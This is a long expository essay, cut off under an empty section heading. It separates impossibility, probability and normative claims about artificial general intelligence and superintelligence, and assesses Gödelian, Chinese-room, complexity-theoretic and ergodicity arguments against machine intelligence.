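# Unlikely, impossible or wrong to build: three different claims about machine intelligence

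## What are the three claims, and how do they differ?

Machine intelligence is a general name for two kinds of system. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can. Superintelligence is a machine that far exceeds the best humans across nearly all intellectual work. People have argued for decades about whether such machines can exist, whether anyone will build them, and whether anyone should. Evidence that answers one of these questions often has no bearing on the others, but people conflate them in ordinary speech.

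The sentence "Machines will never think like us, and should not" can be read as three different claims. The impossibility claim is that no machine can do the full range of human intellectual work, whatever its design and however long engineers try. The probability claim is that nobody is likely to build such a machine before, say, 2060, even if research continues at its present pace. The normative claim is that people ought not to build one, whether or not they can.

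An impossibility claim holds that machine intelligence cannot exist, that humans cannot make it, or that they cannot make it by a stated method. A probability claim assigns a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, to the arrival of machine intelligence. A normative claim concerns what people ought or ought not to do, so facts about what machines can do cannot settle it alone. A person can hold almost any combination of the three. The only incoherent one is to call a system impossible and also give it a good chance of arriving. Someone who expects AGI within ten years may want governments to forbid it, and someone who thinks it impossible may still object to the money spent on trying to build it.

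Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, sorted objections to worrying about advanced AI. "Too Far", the view that superintelligence is hundreds or thousands of years away, is listed with objections about priorities, while "Superintelligence is Impossible" is listed with the technical ones. The ethical objections are reasons not to worry, such as "Let the Smarter Beings Win", and do not include the claim that nobody should build superintelligence. This omission makes sense, since people who think superintelligence is wrong to build usually take its risks seriously. "Skeptic" is therefore a poor label to apply to everyone who speaks against machine intelligence.

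### How the definition changes the claim

Definitions of AGI differ enough that a claim can be true under one and false under another. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define it as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They adapt psychologists' tests for people to measure ten broad abilities, including reasoning, working memory and long-term memory storage. Motor skills don't count. Each ability is worth 10% of the score, and a score of 100% is AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, and both got zero for storing new long-term memories. On this definition, "AGI is impossible" means that no machine will ever pass all the tests that such an adult passes, and a machine that passed them would refute it.

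Other definitions of AGI set different bars. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) includes a table of them. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". According to press reports from December 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft later agreed on a financial threshold of at least $100 billion in profits. Someone could doubt that this threshold will be met for purely commercial reasons, without any view about intelligence. A product can also earn billions without being generally intelligent, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out with the example of the iPhone.

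The philosopher John Searle, writing in 1980, used "strong AI" for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer really is a mind and literally understands things. Someone can reject that thesis and still accept that computers could do all the work of a law firm. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) note that some definitions of machine intelligence concern only what a machine accomplishes, while others concern how it does so. They also note that definitions differ on whether the machine needs a body. The engineer Steve Wozniak, for example, proposed a test in which a machine goes into an average American home and makes coffee, which no system without a body could pass. In the specimen sentence, "think like us" could refer to either process or outcome, so a speaker might mean that machines will never match human work, or only that they will match it by a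 process unlike ours.

Whether AGI is possible also depends on what "general" means. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to most definitions of AGI on the ground that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way. If that is right, and "general" means able to master any task, then AGI may well be impossible. But people can't master every task either, so this would be no reason to doubt that a machine could match them.

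Generality is also distinct from level of ability, as Musser explains in the September 2026 article *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models (systems that learn to predict the next word of a text) were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google concludes that AGI arrived with those models. Joscha Bach, a researcher who adopted the term early, replies that a truly intelligent system would learn better from far less text. The claim that AGI will never arrive is therefore already false by Agüera y Arcas's definition but still open by Bach's.

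Superintelligence has a more settled meaning. Most writers follow the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 definition, an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. David Chalmers, another philosopher, had earlier distinguished a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human from one that exceeds that human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse. Writers still disagree about where AGI ends and superintelligence begins. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar define AGI as the point where an AI performs all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans, which others would call superintelligence or something close to it. A critic could call AGI in their sense impossible and still expect machines as capable as an ordinary office worker.

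Some critics reject the question. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued in 1976 that intelligence means nothing without a frame of reference, so disputes over whether machines may surpass people in general intelligence are "ill-framed and therefore sterile". This isn't a claim of impossibility, because in his view nobody has yet described anything definite enough to call impossible. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also decline to define AGI, and they conclude that researchers should stop treating it as the field's guiding goal and pursue several specific goals instead. This conclusion is normative and would hold even if AGI were certain to be feasible.

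### Four kinds of impossibility

Logical impossibility is the strongest kind. A thing is logically impossible if its description contradicts itself, like a married bachelor, so better technology would not help. A thing is physically impossible if its description makes sense but the laws of nature rule it out, like a refrigerator that runs forever without a power supply. Practical impossibility is weaker still. Nothing in physics prevents a person from counting every grain of sand on a long beach by hand, but nobody has the time. The weakest kind is impossibility by one method. Nobody can reach the Moon in a hot-air balloon, because it needs air to hold it up, but people have been there by rocket.

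Whatever is logically impossible is also physically and practically impossible, but the reverse is not true. When people say that something is possible "in principle" but not "in practice", they mean that it is consistent with logic and physical law, but that people will lack the knowledge, time or resources to do it. A claim that something is practically impossible is close to a claim about probability, because it depends on a forecast of what knowledge and resources people will have.

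A claim about a single method can still come with the hardest kind of proof. Mathematicians showed in the nineteenth century that a compass and an unmarked straightedge cannot divide every angle into three equal parts. The proof is as certain as anything in mathematics, and a straightedge with two marks on it does the job. So the certainty of an impossibility result says little about how much it excludes. An airtight proof about one way of building a machine leaves the other ways alone. (Whether anyone has such a proof for machine intelligence is a separate matter.)

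### The scope of a claim

The scope of a claim has four parts: the system, the method, the date and the conditions. If two people leave one out, they can disagree for years without contradicting each other.

It is hard to specify which system a claim is about. In September 2026, after the release of the model GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I do think we're there". Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, then stated that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no generally accepted test exists. Naming the model is not specific enough either, because results can depend on the software used with it. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard testing software and 99.9% with software that preserved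 its reasoning from one request to the next. A claim about what "Astra" cannot do might therefore be true with the standard software and false with the other. Within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements, OpenAI also announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. According to the company, a stronger internal model produced the proof, and Astra formalized and verified it. The proof is therefore evidence about what AI can do, but not about what Astra can discover.

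The method matters because "no language model will do this" is a much narrower claim than "no computer will", which is narrower than "nothing that people make will". The last claim also covers artificial brains grown from living cells.

Speakers supply a date more often than any other part of the claim, but they seldom supply the rest with it. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that a score of 100% on their test was unlikely within the next year. A year later Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reported that Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, expected AGI in two to three years. These forecasts do not conflict, because they cover different periods and concern different achievements. Hassabis means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. He has proposed an "Einstein Test" to check whether a system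 that knew only the science of 1911 could derive general relativity, which many well-educated adults could not do. "Never" is also a date, and the most demanding one, so a speaker who means "not in my lifetime" should not use it.

Forecasts and normative claims can both depend on conditions, which are easy to forget. A conditional forecast gives a probability that holds only if something else is true. One forecaster may put AGI by 2035 at 60% if governments don't restrict research, while another puts it at 25% all things considered because a ban seems likely. The two may agree completely about the technology. The normative claim "nobody should build superintelligence until someone can control it" stops applying once someone can, whereas "nobody should ever build it" has no such condition.

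### What "can't", "won't" and "should" mean

The three claims are easy to confuse because English uses the same words for all of them. "I can't lift this" describes a limit of strength, "you can't park here" states a rule, and "Sandy cannot be home", said by someone looking at dark windows, is a conclusion from evidence. So "we can't build superintelligence" may be an admission of inability or a moral refusal. "Won't" is also ambiguous, since "it won't rain" is a prediction and "I won't sign" is a refusal. A laboratory director who says "we won't build it" could be making a forecast or a promise. "Should" can express duty ("you should apologize") or expectation ("the parcel should arrive on Friday").

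The most influential account of such words comes from the linguist Angelika Kratzer. In *What 'must' and 'can' must and can mean* (1977), she argued that their meaning is relative to a set of background assumptions. Roughly, "must" marks what follows from those assumptions, and "can" marks what is compatible with them. "Can't" therefore means "incompatible with the background", and unless the speaker spells the background out, the listener has to infer it.

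The rival explanation is that English has several words that sound alike, one "may" for permission and another for likelihood. The handbook chapter *Modality* (2011) sets out Kratzer's case against it. "John may watch TV" could refer to his father's rules, his mother's, a dormitory's or a prison's, and on the rival view each would need its own "may". The same range of meanings appears in French, Italian, Tamil and other languages, which would be an odd coincidence if the words were unrelated. However, a later statistical survey found the pattern less common than linguists had thought.

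Logicians express the idea with possible worlds, meaning complete ways that things could be. Let *p* stand for "a machine does the full range of human intellectual work". Then "possibly *p*" is true if *p* holds in at least one of the worlds that the background assumptions allow, and "*p* is impossible" is true if *p* holds in none of them. The four kinds of impossibility differ only in these assumptions. Logic alone allows the most worlds. Adding the laws of physics leaves fewer, adding the limits of human knowledge, time and money leaves fewer still, and requiring a single method leaves the fewest. The more a speaker assumes, the easier it is to say "impossible" truthfully, but the less the claim rules out. von Fintel (2006), in *Modality and Language*, remarks that convincing examples of the widest, purely logical kind are hard to find in natural language. A listener who hears "impossible"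 in conversation should probably assume that the speaker means something weaker.

To account for obligation, Kratzer's later work adds a ranking. It starts from the circumstances as they are and ranks the ways things could go from there by how well they fit the rules. von Fintel explains the need for this with a parking offence. A city forbids double parking and fines offenders. Robin has double-parked, so Robin must pay a fine. But in a world where everyone obeys the bylaws, nobody double-parks and nobody pays, so "must" can't mean "true in every world where people keep the rules". Kratzer's account avoids this problem because it takes Robin's offence as given. For the same reason, a person who thinks nobody should build superintelligence can add, without contradiction, that a company which has built it must keep it under guard.

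A normative claim is also consistent with expecting people to ignore it. Von Fintel observes that "I should go to confession, but I'm not going to" sounds fine, whereas the same sentence with "must" sounds wrong. "Nobody should build AGI, but somebody will" is likewise consistent.

Kratzer's account suggests that speakers can fix this simply by stating the background in a phrase that begins with "in view of". "In view of the laws of physics, no machine can think like us" is an impossibility claim. "In view of progress so far, no machine is likely to think like us by 2060" is a probability claim. "In view of the harm it could do, nobody should build such a machine" is a normative claim. With the background stated, readers can see that each claim calls for a different reply.

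### Evidence for and against each claim

One working machine refutes a claim of impossibility if the machine is of the kind the claim rules out. Decades of failure do not prove the claim, since they are equally consistent with the task being merely hard. The same machine would not refute a forecaster who had given it a 10% chance, because events with a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. A long run of such surprises, though, would suggest that the forecaster's estimates were too low. The machine's existence also would not show that building it was right.

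| Claim | Evidence that supports it | Evidence that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Impossibility: nobody can build the system | A proof that its description contradicts itself or that it would break a law of nature; for one method, a proof of that method's limits | A working example within the claim's scope. A flaw in the proof removes the support without showing that the system is possible |
| Probability: the system is unlikely by a given date | Rates of past progress, known obstacles, the record of similar forecasts | No single outcome, unless the credence was 0 or 1; new evidence can make the forecast unreasonable, and a poor record over many forecasts discredits the forecaster's method |
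| Normative: nobody should build the system | A moral principle together with facts about harms, benefits and alternatives | No fact alone; a false factual premise, a good argument against the principle, or weightier reasons for building can defeat the case |

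## What would it take to show that machine intelligence is impossible?

A proof that something is impossible has to describe the thing precisely enough to reason about it with logic or mathematics. Most attempts to prove machine intelligence impossible run into trouble because the description the proof relies on does not fit the machines, or the people, that the conclusion is about. Critics have started from a theorem about arithmetic, a story about a person who knows no Chinese, a theorem about learning and a theory of complex systems. These arguments reach quite different conclusions, though people often quote them as if they reached the same one.

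### Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a fixed list of starting assumptions, or axioms, and fixed rules for deriving statements from them. It is consistent if it never yields both a statement and its denial. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed how to write, for any consistent system S that covers simple arithmetic, a sentence G that amounts to "S does not prove G". If S proved G, it could also prove that it proves G, which contradicts G, so S would be inconsistent. A consistent S therefore does not prove G, and since this is what G amounts to, G is true.

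The philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that nobody can have a mechanical model of the mind, "not even in principle". A machine has a definite number of kinds of operation and a definite number of built-in assumptions. Someone with enough time and paper could therefore write out everything it does as steps in a formal proof, so the arithmetical truths it can produce are the theorems of some formal system. If that system is consistent, it has a Gödel sentence, which the machine cannot produce as true. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true, so the machine is not a complete model of that person's mind. The same reasoning applies to any machine.

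An obvious reply is to add the missing sentence to the machine. Lucas answered that this makes a different machine, with its own Gödel sentence. Engineers could give the machine a procedure for adding Gödel sentences without end, but the procedure has to follow some finite rule, so the enlarged system has a Gödel sentence too. A machine could also try out new axioms and drop the bad ones. Gödel's method still applies if the machine picks the axioms by rule, and a machine that picks them at random will not seem very intelligent.

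The argument aims at logical impossibility, but it would rule out only a machine that can do everything a mind can do, without exception. Lucas accepted that machines might outdo people in nearly all respects, and called the question they could not answer "niggling". A machine that failed only to prove its own Gödel sentence could run a hospital, design aircraft, and score 100% on the test that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed for AGI. So even if Lucas was right, most of what people now mean by AGI and superintelligence would still be possible.

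Lucas also left room for artificial minds. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) had suggested that machines above some critical level of complexity might begin to have ideas of their own. Lucas thought this implausible but possible. He argued that if such a thing answered its own Gödel question correctly, it would no longer be a machine "within the meaning of the act", and its makers would have created a mind by a new method besides having children. People might therefore build a mind out of valves and relays without refuting Lucas, because he would not call it a machine. This also means that his thesis is not about what people can build.

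Turing answered what he called the "mathematical objection" in 1950. He had proved the limit behind it in the 1930s: for any digital computer, there are yes-or-no questions that it will answer wrongly or never answer. He replied that nobody had proved the human intellect to be free of such limits. He added that people often give wrong answers too, and that a person who catches out one machine has not beaten all of them. *Alan Turing and the Mathematical Objection* also attributes to him the idea that a computer could get round the limits by learning new rules, as human mathematicians presumably do.

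Lucas objected that the point about beating all machines at once is irrelevant, because the mechanist needs a single machine that matches a mind, and Lucas could fault any machine the mechanist named. That seems right, but Turing's short reply still holds, because Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* S is consistent, then G is true. S can prove that conditional too, but by Gödel's second theorem it cannot prove its own consistency. To do better than the machine, a person has to know that the machine is consistent, and by hypothesis the machine completely describes that person's own mathematical reasoning.

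People may not know whether their own reasoning is consistent. The philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas that human beings might be inconsistent machines. Lucas replied that people contradict themselves by mistake and withdraw a contradiction when they notice it, while a system that contains one can prove anything. But a contradiction could be so deep that nobody has noticed it, as happened with early set theory. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* gives another example of fallibility, Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem, which nobody refuted until 1890.

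Other critics accept that people are consistent and still reject the conclusion. Paul Benacerraf argued in 1967 that the system behind human reasoning may be so complicated that nobody could write down its Gödel sentence. People would then be machines that cannot identify the sentence they are unable to prove. C. H. Whiteley offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Anyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas can't assert it without contradiction. People evidently have limits of this kind too, so such limits do not separate them from machines.

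The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in two books and gave a new version of it in the second, *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Suppose a formal system F captures a mathematician's reasoning. The mathematician knows this reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to true conclusions. So F is sound, and so is F′, which is F plus the assumption "I am F". The mathematician can therefore see that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. But F′ can't prove that sentence, and if F captures the mathematician's reasoning, the mathematician reasons exactly as F′ does. This is a contradiction, so no formal system captures the mathematician's reasoning.

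David Chalmers, in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995), found Penrose's later argument more interesting than the earlier version and noted that most readers had overlooked it. He thought its weak point was the premise that mathematicians know they are sound, and he tried to show that this premise leads to a contradiction. Another reviewer, Daryl McCullough, granted that people cannot formalize their own reasoning and be certain that the result is sound. He concluded that this is a limit on how well people can reason about their own reasoning and gives them no advantage over computers. Sarma (2006), in *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis*, passed on McCullough's conclusion to a mailing list for logicians.

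In a 1951 lecture, Gödel himself drew the more careful conclusion that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or some mathematical problems are absolutely unsolvable. Lucas thought that Gödel privately rejected the second option, but the theorem does not rule out either one. More recent work has mostly dropped the contrast between machines and people. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning (2025)* examines the limits of AI in light of Gödel's results, and disclaims any attempt to separate AI from human reasoning. *Provability of Consistency (2026)* challenges the supposed blind spot itself. It argues that the sentence Gödel used to express consistency requires more than consistency does, and that ordinary arithmetic can verify its own consistency in a different form. Lucas could reply that Gödel's sentence remains unprovable and that he needs only one such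 sentence, but it would then be harder to explain why that sentence matters.

### The Chinese room

Some people would deny that a machine thinks no matter how well it answered questions. The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said in 1949 that a machine would equal a brain only if it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it had felt. Turing replied that by this standard, the only way to be sure that a machine or another person thinks is to be that machine or person. To avoid endless argument, people follow "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He imagined an oral examination in which a machine defends its choice of words in a sonnet, and doubted that Jefferson would dismiss a machine that could keep answering well.

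John Searle's 1980 thought experiment starts from a system that passes such an examination. Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits in a locked room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in slips of paper with Chinese characters on them, and he uses the rulebook to choose which characters to pass back, going only by their shapes. The replies read like those of a native speaker, so the people outside believe that someone in the room understands Chinese, but Searle doesn't understand a word. A computer running the same rules as a program also handles symbols only by their form, so it has nothing that Searle lacks. Running the program is therefore not enough for understanding Chinese. Searle held that the same is true of any program, because following rules about the form of symbols is never enough to understand what they mean.

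Searle argued that running the right program can't by itself produce a mind. This is a claim about what logically follows from running a program, so it is close to a claim of logical impossibility. He still thought that some machines can understand. In his view, brains are machines of a kind and they understand, so an artificial device with the same causal powers as a brain might understand too.

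Critics most often reply that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole room understands Chinese even though he does not. Searle answered that he could memorize the rulebook and work outdoors, so that he was the whole system, and he still would not understand. Another reply puts the program in a robot with cameras and limbs, so that its symbols are connected to the things they stand for. Searle countered that the camera would only bring in more symbols. A third reply has the program copy the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle imagined someone opening and closing valves in a network of water pipes laid out like those neurons, and denied that either the person or the pipes would understand.

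The dispute is about whether an intuition about the person following the rulebook can settle the question for the whole system. A rulebook this good would be unimaginably large, and a person working through it by hand might need centuries to produce a single reply. Intuitions about something on that scale may be unreliable, but there is no agreed theory of understanding that would settle the question without them.

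The Chinese room argument doesn't matter for a forecast about AGI if AGI means a machine that can do a certain range of work. The room is assumed to give perfect answers, so the argument is no reason to think that machines will never match human performance.

### Learning human behaviour from data

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, the cognitive scientists van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) deny that machines will match human performance. They accept that human thinking may be a form of computation, which a computer could in principle carry out, but they deny that anyone can find the right program in practice by learning from data. They argue that this problem is intractable, meaning that the resources needed to solve it grow explosively as its size increases. If a problem of size *n* takes 2ⁿ steps, then at *n* = 300 the steps outnumber the atoms in the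 observable universe.

Their theorem concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI. Ingenia can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution *D*, which pairs situations with the ways people behave in them. The data contain no errors, any learning method is available, and a suitable program certainly exists. The standard for success is very low. In each situation *s*, only some of the possible behaviours are human-like. If *B* is the set of all behaviours and *B*ₛ the human-like ones, a random guess is right with probability |*B*ₛ|/|*B*|. Ingenia has to find a program *A*, no longer than a fixed limit, for which

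Pr[*A*(*s*) is in *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*),

where *n* measures the complexity of the situations and ε(*n*) is a small margin that does not shrink too fast as *n* grows. She doesn't even have to succeed every time, only with a probability that isn't negligible.

The proof runs through a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver receives pairs (*x*, *y*), where *x* is a string of 0s and 1s and *y* is a single 0 or 1. The puzzle comes with a promise that one of two things is true: either some short, fast program predicts *y* from *x* perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The solver has to say which. This sounds easy, but Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that it is intractable. Now suppose that Ingenia had a fast learning method. The solver could run it on the pairs and test the resulting program on fresh ones. A program that beat chance would mean that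 the perfect predictor exists, and repeated failure would mean that it doesn't. Ingenia's method would then solve an intractable puzzle quickly, so there is no such method. (Strictly, the result is that her problem is "NP-hard". Nearly all computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for such problems, but nobody has proved it.)

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the error in the step where the solver applies Ingenia's method to the puzzle. That method was supposed to learn human behaviour, but the pairs in the puzzle can come from any distribution that a computer can sample in reasonable time. A method that works well on human behaviour might fail completely on those pairs, and then we could conclude nothing about the puzzle from its failure. The proof holds only if the method has to work on every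 such distribution. But then the theorem is about learning in general, and computer scientists have long known that some easily computed functions, which cryptographers rely on, are impossible to learn from examples.

Guerzhoy also shows that no step of the proof changes if "human behaviour" is replaced with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a well-known collection of images. The proof would then show that learning to label those photographs is intractable, although neural networks learned to do it in 2012. It would even apply to telling dark pictures from bright ones. Proving that a whole class of problems is hard doesn't show that a particular member of the class is hard, because that member may have structure that makes it easy. Human behaviour has a great deal of structure; chess players, for example, mostly make legal moves.

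This objection seems decisive against the theorem as a result about people. One way to save the theorem would be to show that some human behaviour cannot be learned from examples. People can, for instance, encrypt messages by hand with a secret key, and no learner could predict the results without the key. But no person could either, so failing at this would hardly count against a machine. Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that human behaviour *is* learnable. Both sides also agree that nobody has proved AGI to be inevitable. Van Rooij and colleagues set out to attack the claim that it is, and that requires far less than a proof that AGI is intractable.

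*The Relativity of AGI (2026)* draws on a related mathematical result, the "no free lunch" theorems, to explain why no learner can be general in the sense of mastering every task. The theorems show that all learning methods have the same expected error when averaged over every possible task, so a method that does better on some tasks must do worse on others. This limit applies to people too, yet they learn languages and trades because the tasks they meet in life are a tiny and orderly part of all possible tasks.

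The theorem is also about resemblance to people rather than ability. A chess program that always finds a better move than any human would does not behave like a human, so it would fail Ingenia's test. Even if the theorem were repaired, it would not rule out a machine that does human work in a nonhuman way. Van Rooij and colleagues go on to say that any AI built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind, but this claim about probability can be no more certain than the proof behind it.

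### Complex systems and the argument from physics

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), reply to their critics and restate the thesis of their 2022 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, that AGI is "mathematically impossible". Their claim covers every machine that runs algorithms, whatever its design, and depends on the idea of ergodicity.

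A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble from Ole Peters. In each round, a coin toss multiplies the player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average of the two is 1.05, so the average wealth of a large group of players grows by 5% a round. But a player who wins about as often as they lose multiplies their wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 every two rounds, a loss of about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, players who began with $100 will have more than $13,000 on average, because a few will be extremely rich, but the typical player will have about 50 cents.

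Machine learning also relies on averages, because a learning algorithm adjusts a model until its average error on past data is small. This guarantees a small error on new cases only if they come from the same distribution as the old ones. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human beings and their surroundings are complex systems that never settle into a fixed distribution, so no sample of past behaviour, however large, can represent future behaviour. They conclude that adequate models of human intelligence "cannot be obtained", and that no computer will ever have general intelligence, because a computer can only run a model that somebody has obtained.

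The gamble is non-ergodic, yet simple arithmetic predicts what will happen to the typical player, so non-ergodicity alone doesn't establish the conclusion. Landgrebe and Smith say that the example does not carry over to real complex systems, but then their argument depends on a separate claim about those systems. Losing a guarantee of success also doesn't make failure certain. A doctor who meets a new disease has no guarantee that earlier training will help, but it often does. Landgrebe and Smith also hold that the human brain responds adequately to non-ergodic events without any preparation. Evolution produced that brain without a model of anything. If one physical system can cope with an unpredictable world, that unpredictability alone doesn't prevent another from doing so.

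The most common argument on the other side comes from physics. The brain is a finite physical system, and the physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985 that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any such system. (He had a quantum computer in mind, because an ordinary one can't perfectly simulate quantum systems.) So a computer could in principle simulate a brain, and the simulation would do whatever the brain does. If this is right, general intelligence in a machine is neither logically nor physically impossible.

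Landgrebe and Smith make three replies. The first, which is fair, is that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture about physics and not a theorem, so someone who rejects it can reject the argument. (Penrose would also reject it, since he thinks consciousness depends on quantum processes in the brain that no computer can reproduce. But a device that used the same processes might still be conscious.) The second is that simulating a brain would require the equations and starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, along with everything around them, and nobody can measure that. This is a serious practical obstacle to copying a particular brain atom by atom, but it doesn't show that a useful simulation needs anything like that much detail, or that machine intelligence has to copy a brain.

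The last reply is that an exact simulation of one brain would follow only one path of a non-ergodic system and would not predict an open environment. This is the weakest reply, because a living brain also follows only one path, and its owner can't predict the environment either. If a simulated brain could do everything the original could, it would be as intelligent as the original.

Landgrebe and Smith call their claim "modal and universal", meaning that no machine will *ever* achieve AGI. Yet they accept that the claim is compatible with simulation in principle, and say they deny that anyone can obtain the models in practice. So although they use the word "mathematically", they are arguing for practical impossibility. They don't believe humans can create mathematics able to model a complex system as a whole, even with help from learning algorithms. This is a forecast about future mathematics,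 which may be correct but doesn't have the certainty of a theorem.

Landgrebe and Smith are careful about their evidence, though. Much of their essay attacks the tests that companies use to show progress. In February 2026, for example, OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming skill, after its staff looked at 138 problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Landgrebe and Smith point out that flaws in the tests do not support their own thesis, because a broken test can't show whether an ability is present or absent.

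### The parody

*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, a parody published by Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues on April 1, 2017, argues that no machine could ever be larger than a human being. It takes seven arguments against machine intelligence and replaces intelligence with size. Cranes and ships are larger than people, so any of these arguments whose premises are still true after the substitution must be invalid. Guerzhoy's example of the ImageNet photographs uses the same method.

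The parody's first argument is that human growth is irreducibly complex, so people will never understand it and can never build anything larger than a person. Anyone who argues that nobody can build a machine to match the brain because nobody understands the brain makes the same mistake. The objection partly applies to Landgrebe and Smith. They add the premise that a computer can only reproduce behaviour that somebody has modelled, and no similar premise is true of cranes. But their argument then depends on that premise, and a system can perhaps be as intelligent as a person without containing a model of one, just as a crane can be taller than a person without growing as people do.

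According to the "hard problem of largeness", machines might take up a lot of space but will never *truly* be large, in the sense in which a person can be larger than life. This parodies the inference from doubt about machines' inner experience to doubt about their abilities. Searle did not make that inference, though people who quote him often do. Another argument consists of references to quantum mechanics and Gödel's theorem, some irrelevant equations, and a statement that the remaining details are too technical to include. It fairly mocks readers who cite Gödel without giving the steps of the argument. Lucas and Penrose did give the steps, so anyone who disagrees with them has to find the faulty one.

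The parody also argues that "human-level largeness" is meaningless because nobody has said whether it refers to height, weight or volume. It explains the fear of large machines by evolution and concludes that the fear must be unfounded. It also argues that a machine and a human together will always be larger than the machine alone, which is true but doesn't limit the machine's size.

In a footnote to their parody, Garfinkel and colleagues explain why they set out to prove that supersized machines are impossible rather than unlikely to arrive soon. They write that many of the academics who worry about such machines already accept that they are unlikely to arrive soon, but think it is worth preparing for distant or improbable events, as people do when they wear seatbelts. To show that such preparation is pointless, a critic would need something close to a proof of impossibility, which may be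 one reason critics try to give one.

### What the proofs of 2026 refute

OpenAI's computer-checked Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026 shows that the equations can break down and predict infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on a fluid. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers, followed in November, and AI also helped to find it. Mathematicians had failed for generations to solve either problem.

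The proofs refute some impossibility claims. Turing's 1950 list of things people said a machine would never do included "do something really new", and Ada Lovelace had written in the 1840s that Charles Babbage's planned computer could not originate anything. As general claims about machines, these are now false if a new proof of a famous conjecture counts as new. Anyone who held that research mathematics needs an insight no computer can supply was also mistaken, at least in thinking that a computer could not produce the results of that insight.

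Mathematical discoveries by computers do not weaken Lucas's argument. He expected machines to outdo people in nearly all respects, and a system that proved the Riemann hypothesis would still have a Gödel sentence of its own. Penrose's position is harder to defend. His formal argument implies that computers must fail only on rather special sentences, but he used it to argue that mathematical understanding as a whole is beyond computation. Computers have now produced mathematics that the best human mathematicians had failed to find. A defender of Penrose can reply that the computers did not understand it, but this changes a claim about what computers can do into one much closer to Searle's.

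The proofs don't affect the Chinese room argument, since Searle already grants that the room gives perfect answers. His argument would be no stronger or weaker if the room produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The proofs don't contradict the theorem of van Rooij and colleagues either, because it is about imitating what people do. Van Rooij and colleagues also hold that rigorous tests reveal how unlike people AI systems are, but a computer check tests only whether a proof is correct, not whether the system that found it behaves like a human mathematician.

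The proofs bear on one of Landgrebe and Smith's predictions. A month after the Navier–Stokes result, they wrote that properly designed tests would show machines unable to cope with sequences of text that are absent from their training material. No machine's training material contains the proof of an open problem. They could answer that they meant the kind of novelty found in a conversation or a day's work on a building site, which lack the fixed and explicit rules of mathematics. A theorem can't refute that narrower claim, but a machine that did such work well for years, while the work itself kept changing, would refute it.

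## What does it mean to call machine intelligence unlikely?

Most people who doubt that machine intelligence will arrive do not claim to have proof. In *Should we be afraid of AI?*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi (2017) wrote that "true AI is not logically impossible, but it is utterly implausible". He argued that nobody knows how to begin engineering it, partly because people understand so little about their own brains, so he advised readers not to worry about it.

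Floridi called machine intelligence "implausible" because we don't know how to begin engineering it, but gave no date or probability. Not knowing how to begin is a good reason to doubt that an intelligent machine will be built within two years, but a poor reason to doubt that one ever will be. In 1920 nobody knew how to begin engineering a nuclear reactor, and physicists had one running in 1942. Without a date, a reader can't tell whether "implausible" means implausible this decade or implausible ever.

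### How the period changes the answer

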